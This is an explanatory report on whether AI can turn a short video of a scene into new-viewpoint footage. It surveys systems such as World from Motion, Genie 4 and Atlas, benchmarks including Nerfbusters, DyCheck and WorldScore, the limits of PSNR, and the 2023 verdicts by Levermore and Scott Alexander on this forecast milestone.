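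A score of 20 dB means a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full range, compared with about 4% for the best static captures. Competing systems do much worse on DyCheck. In one comparison, ReCamMaster scored 10.96 dB, GEN3C 12.06 dB and World from Motion 18.45 dB. Framing may explain part of ReCamMaster's deficit, since the network receives no information about the camera's field of view, and PSNR drops sharply when a good picture is slightly out of place. On five synthetic videos from the collection used to train both systems, ReCamMaster still scored far below direct generation by World from Motion, at 19.48 dB compared with 27.43 dB.

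Larger networks seem to help. Replacing World from Motion's 14-billion-parameter video model with a 1.3-billion-parameter version lowered its score by almost 0.9 dB. Accurate geometry mattered more. When Zhu and colleagues estimated depth separately for each video in the training data instead of jointly, the score fell by almost 4 dB. The system processes long videos in overlapping sections, so it has no fixed length limit, though errors may build up from one section to the next.

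### Explorable worlds

World models generate a place that a user can move around in. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released in October 2026, does this in real time from text and image prompts. *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* (杨, 2026) reports that a session can last two minutes, up from about one for Genie 3 in 2025, and that the system needs no 3D map prepared in advance. It generates the surroundings as the user moves, while Google's Gemini models plan in the background to prevent contradictions. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that longer sessions still have visible faults.

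Genie 4 does a different task from the one in the milestone. A user could give it one frame from the clip of the flat as the image prompt, but this would discard everything in the other frames, and Genie 4 would invent the rooms outside that frame. It outputs a stream of images and no 3D model.

World Labs' *Marble* (2025) is much closer to the survey's wording. It accepts video as well as text, images and rough 3D layouts, and it exports the resulting world as Gaussian splats, a mesh or a video. The public has had access since November 2025, and developers have been able to build it into their own software since January 2026. Because Marble produces a complete 3D model, new paths through the place stay consistent. The list of accepted inputs doesn't show how faithfully it can reproduce a real house from a short clip.

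World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the company's newer model in September. The model is designed to reconstruct real places as well as generate imaginary ones. It attaches a 3D position to each input image and generates new frames using all the images as context. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video, as well as explicit 3D outputs. World Labs reports that it outperforms models trained only for 3D reconstruction and often gives faithful results from two or three images. The company opened Atlas to developers in November.

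Atlas can use over a hundred images of a scene, which is roughly what the one-minute clip of the flat provides after removing near-duplicates. The frames would presumably need camera poses first, which the methods from the previous section can supply. Atlas is probably the most capable system available in late 2026 for a static house. Its demonstrations on moving scenes are less relevant to the milestone because they use footage from three to five cameras, as Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* notes. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) describes a faster variant that lets people explore scenes live at up to 15 frames a second, though it needs a powerful graphics chip in a data centre.

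### Fidelity or a complete picture

Atlas, from World Labs, illustrates the choice that all these systems involve. From one ground-level photo of a garden, it generates an aerial view in which the garden is accurate and everything around it is invented. A second photo, of the cottage next door, makes the cottage accurate too, but the model still invents the main house. With a third photo, the whole scene is accurate.

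All three aerial views can look equally finished, which is a problem if the user needs to know what is really there. A film director who wants a different camera move will usually prefer a plausible wall to a hole. World Labs also suggests using Atlas to inspect progress on a construction site, where an invented pipe could be worse than a gap. A user who needs an accurate view should take more pictures, or leave the holes in and accept a less realistic video.

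Some systems also let developers adjust how closely the output follows the reconstruction. At each step, World from Motion predicts one direction with the 3D renderings, v₃D, and another without them, v₀. It then combines them:

v = v₀ + γ·(v₃D − v₀).

At γ = 0 the renderings have no effect, and at higher values the video follows them more closely, including any mistakes they contain. In tests, removing this adjustment lowered accuracy by only 0.07 dB. The adjustment also can't recover information that the clip never recorded.

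Marking the invented parts would be more useful for many people. Running a generator several times with different noise gives a rough guide, because areas that change between results are probably guesses. However, the network could also make the same wrong guess every time. World from Motion could label invented parts more directly, since it adds new Gaussians at the depths it estimates for the generated views. Software could tag these Gaussians and let the user hide them, but the tags would be approximate because later fitting adjusts all the Gaussians using both real and generated footage.

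## Testing the result, and the verdicts given so far

Most of the scores for static scenes in the previous sections come from held-out frames on the original camera path, which is a much easier test than the milestone. If someone keeps three frames a second from a walk through a flat, each held-out frame is about 40 centimetres from a training frame on either side, and all three face nearly the same way. A good score on such frames is weak evidence that a method can render the view from the far side of the room.

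### Filming each scene twice

For *Nerfbusters*, Warburg, Weber and colleagues (2023) filmed 12 scenes twice with a handheld phone. They fitted a model to the first video, which lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and used the second, shot from different positions, only for testing. This is close to the milestone's wording, since the input is a short video and the output follows a different camera path.

They also measured how far each test picture was from the nearest training picture, in their own scenes and in older collections. Positions are scaled so that all of a scene's cameras fit in a box two units wide.

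| Test scenes | Average difference in direction | Average difference in position |
|---|---|---|
| Nerfbusters, two paths | 28.5° | 0.62 |
| Computer-generated objects from the 2020 NeRF tests | 18.1° | 0.29 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 benchmark | 10.5° | 0.07 |
| Phone scenes from the 2020 NeRF tests | 2.1° | 0.24 |

Ordinary radiance fields can't fill in unseen regions, so Warburg and colleagues left those regions out of the score. They trained a reference model on both videos. For each test pixel, they used the model's depth to find the matching point in 3D and checked whether any frame of the first video showed it.

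They reported two other image scores alongside PSNR. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images and reaches 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained network and measures how much its internal responses differ, so lower is better. Nerfacto, a radiance field method that combines several published improvements, produced these results:

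| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Pixels scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerfacto, first video only | 17.00 dB | 0.527 | 0.380 | 90% |
| The same, with empty space enforced where no camera looked | 17.81 dB | 0.554 | 0.343 | 85% |
| The same, with the full Nerfbusters clean-up | 17.99 dB | 0.606 | 0.250 | 63% |
| Nerfacto, both videos | 25.98 dB | 0.859 | 0.102 | 89% |

The model in the last row had already been fitted to the test frames, so its score is a rough ceiling for this footage, not a fair comparison. The ordinary model scores 9 dB lower. At 17 dB, a typical pixel is off by 14% of the full range, compared with 5% at 26 dB. These errors are in regions that the first video showed, so missing information about hidden surfaces can't explain them.

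The clean-up uses a small diffusion model, trained on fragments of 3D shapes, to detect and delete implausible fragments such as floaters. It also deletes some real surfaces, and the scoring skips the resulting holes, so part of the improvement may come from dropping difficult pixels. Most of the gain in PSNR came from the simpler rule about empty space.

### Moving scenes

Testing on moving scenes requires a second camera running at the same time, since nobody can film the same moment again later. In *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis*, Hang Gao (not the Gao who led CAT3D), Li and colleagues (2022) found a serious flaw in earlier tests. The test designers had built their input "videos" by alternating between frames from two or more cameras. This gave the model views of a moving person from several sides at almost the same moment, which a single phone can't capture.

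Of the 23 multi-camera sequences that earlier researchers had used for their scores, 22 jumped in this way, and the other showed a scene that hardly moved. In one collection, the viewpoint moved around the subject at about 200 degrees a second. To match that from three metres away, a person would have to run around the subject at about ten metres a second, roughly the speed of an Olympic sprinter.

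When Gao and colleagues gave the models only one camera's frames, PSNR fell by 1–2 dB, even though they scored only the pixels that the input frames had shown. They then recorded new footage with one moving phone and two fixed cameras well away from it. This footage showed people, pets and objects moving in more varied ways, and scores fell by another 4–5 dB. The best method scored 16.96 dB, even though training had used the phone's depth sensor data. In one sequence, none of the models could produce a valid human shape.

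This footage became the DyCheck test, which can be used to measure some of the progress since. On the parts of the scene that the clip showed, World from Motion scored about 3 dB above the best 2022 result in 2026, though Gao and colleagues used a different rule for choosing pixels. Its directly generated video allows a safer comparison. When scored over the whole image, including unseen regions that the 2022 models didn't have to draw, that video still beat the best 2022 result by almost 2 dB.

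### Why a blur can beat a good guess

PSNR can penalise a plausible guess more heavily than a blur. Suppose a hidden patch of wall is equally likely to be dark (0.2) or light (0.8). A system that paints it mid-grey (0.5) always has a squared error of 0.09. A system that picks dark or light at random has no error half the time and a squared error of 0.36 the other half, for an average of 0.18.

The same ratio holds more generally. If the possible values of a pixel have variance σ², painting their average gives an expected squared error of σ², and drawing one of them at random gives 2σ². Because of this doubling, a system that invents perfectly realistic hidden surfaces will score about 3 dB lower on them than one that paints the average, which viewers would see as a blur.

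LPIPS penalises blur more than PSNR does, but it also compares the result with a single true picture, so a plausible but wrong guess at an unseen region still counts as an error. The two scores can rank methods differently even on regions that the clip did show. On the new footage from Gao and colleagues, the simplest method had the best PSNR, while a more elaborate one, HyperNeRF, had the best LPIPS. On easier footage, HyperNeRF's pictures looked the most realistic but sometimes had the wrong shapes.

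### 3D consistency in generated video

When a model generates a place from one picture or a line of text, there is often no real footage to compare the result with, but researchers can still check whether the video contradicts itself. *WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 tasks. Most tasks supply an image, a description of what should come into view, and a camera movement specified in both numbers and words.

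The 3D consistency score uses software estimates of every pixel's depth to calculate where each point should appear in the next frame, and measures how far off that point is. A separate camera control score combines errors in rotation and position. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

The six models that build 3D scenes scored 85–94 for camera control, while the 13 video models scored only 22–40. The gap in 3D consistency was much smaller. The best video model, a version of CogVideoX, scored 86, compared with 77–90 for the 3D scene models. That result probably overstates the video models' ability. Duan and colleagues observe that models that start from an image tend to stay close to its viewpoint, and a scene is easier to keep consistent when the camera barely moves.

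The consistency score also compares only neighbouring frames, so it could stay high even if the camera leaves a kitchen and the window is on another wall when it returns 30 seconds later. That error would spoil a walk through a house. The camera scores are probably out of date too, since systems such as ReCamMaster now take a precise camera path as input.

Another approach is to train a network to tell real video from generated video. For *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World* (2025), Chang, Liu and colleagues collected 80,000 real four-second clips. They used the first frame of each to generate a matching clip with Stable Video Diffusion, an open video model. Their network, L3DE, uses visual features, motion between frames, and estimated depth. Its score, from 0 to 1, is its confidence that a clip is real.

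Of the six commercial and open models in the supplementary material, OpenAI's Sora has the highest score, 0.89, and Luma Dream Machine the lowest, 0.51. When used to detect generated video, L3DE was right 73% of the time on average but only 56% for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, used a different set of Sora clips, and a network given only the depth estimates was right 80% of the time.

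Sora's high average doesn't mean its geometry was nearly perfect, since one clip with a person of the wrong size scored 0.002. L3DE is also an imperfect measure of geometry. Its overall score correlated at 0.76 with how well the videos could be reconstructed in 3D, but its score based on depth alone correlated at only 0.31.

The reconstruction experiment is more relevant to the milestone. Chang and colleagues took 15 scenes from public collections and used Kling, a commercial video model, to generate footage between two real frames of each scene. They then fitted Gaussians to the real and generated videos. The generated videos gave worse reconstructions, even though the team had kept generating clips until software could recover the camera poses from at least one per scene. Footage that looks right can therefore be a poor basis for a 3D model. The video models were general-purpose and lacked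 the 3D guidance that World from Motion uses, and the clips lasted only a few seconds.

### A test for the house example

None of these tests covers the survey's example of a walk through a house, but a new test could. Someone would film two one-minute walks through the same house, in the same light and with nothing moved. The second walk could go through the rooms in the opposite direction, so that the camera films the other side of most furniture. The system would receive the first video and the camera path of the second, but none of the second video's frames.

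The testers then need to know which parts of the scene in the second video also appear in the first. They could scan the house with a laser, find the 3D point behind each pixel of the second video, and check whether any frame of the first shows that point. They have to account for objects that block the view, or they would count the wall behind a wardrobe as seen.

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how faithfully the new video reproduces regions seen in the original. PSNR is very sensitive to small shifts, so it would also help to have someone check whether the doors, windows and pictures are in the right places.

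It is important to keep the two kinds of region separate. Suppose the first video showed 80% of the pixels, and the system scores 24 dB on those and 12 dB on the rest. The combined error is

0.8·10^(−2.4) + 0.2·10^(−1.2) ≈ 0.0158,

or about 18 dB. The unseen fifth of the image accounts for 80% of that error, so a whole-image score would mostly measure how luckily the system guessed.

To test whether the invented content in the unseen regions looks real, testers could cut short clips in which these regions fill much of the frame, show each next to the matching real clip, and ask viewers which is real. The viewers should be people who don't know the house and haven't seen the first video, since anyone else could spot a wrong painting from memory. Both clips should have the same resolution and compression, or viewers may choose the sharper one.

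If viewers can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time. With 200 independent choices, the standard error is √(0.5·0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so 95% of results from pure guessing would lie within about 7 points of 50%. If viewers pick the real clip 130 times out of 200, or 65%, they can clearly see a difference. A result of 52% would not show that they can't, because even if viewers could pick the right clip 55% of the time, a test of this size would fail to detect it in about seven cases out of ten. The choices should also come from many viewers and many houses, since 200 choices about one flat would be weak evidence about houses in general.

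The survey did not specify a test in which viewers try to pick out the real video. A generated video could be "realistic" in the ordinary sense even if careful viewers picked out the real one 65% of the time, so requiring a result near 50% would be stricter than the survey's wording.

### The verdicts from 2023

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, in a post that AI Impacts also published. He judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been met, including this one. He counted a task only if a lab had publicly done it, which is stricter than the survey's definition of feasible. He called his judgements "a little subjective" and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 tasks met.

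However, his table mislabels the task as "Generate video from a photograph", which gives the wrong input and omits the 3D model and the new angle. A system that animated a photo would fit that description. The label is probably a slip, because the row's forecasts are the right ones for this milestone and a footnote calls the task "Video scene". But the table gives only a verdict of "TRUE", with the reasons in a separate appendix, so it is weak evidence on its own.

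The verdict also affects the forecasters' measured accuracy. Levermore used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0) and averages the results. He rounded the forecast for this task down to 10%, so counting it as met adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the total, while counting it as unmet would add 0.01. Over 32 tasks, the verdict changes the average by 0.025, nearly the difference between the 0.21 he gave the forecasters and the 0.24 they would have received if they had expected everything 1.2 times sooner.

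A few months later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave two incompatible verdicts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). His table for the 2016 forecasts says that AI reached the milestone in 2021, but his table for the 2022 forecasts and a third table comparing the two surveys mark it as not yet reached. His text has the same conflict, so this isn't just a misplaced symbol in a table. He counts the milestone among the six that arrived early under the 2016 forecasts, but not among the nine that did under the 2022 forecasts. He doesn't name a system that met it in 2021. He had also commented on a draft of Levermore's post, so his grading isn't fully independent of Levermore's.

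Alexander was mainly interested in how people make such forecasts. He found that between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted date moved three years later, even though AI was advancing quickly. Some 2022 answers look especially bad. Respondents expected AI to take until 2027 to beat top poker players, but it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five more of the tasks within months of the survey, though respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. He suggests that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a fairly hard task and give much the same delay whenever someone asks.

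That explanation fits this milestone poorly. The median date moved only from 2026 to 2027, so the expected wait fell from ten years to five. If respondents had repeated "ten years", the date would have moved to 2032. In 2023, the 50% date moved earlier, whereas a fixed delay would have moved it later.

His other complaint, that the 2022 respondents overlooked things AI could already do, depends on which of his tables is right. If AI had met the milestone in 2021, a forecast of 2027 was a serious mistake. The main technique was available by then, and *NeRF Explosion 2020*, an annotated bibliography, describes a wave of follow-up work that began within months of the first neural radiance fields. But Gao and colleagues in October 2022 and Warburg and colleagues in April 2023 both reported large errors when leading methods drew a scene from well outside the path of a short phone video. Respondents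 in mid-2022 therefore had good reason to think the problem was still open, even if five more years was too long.
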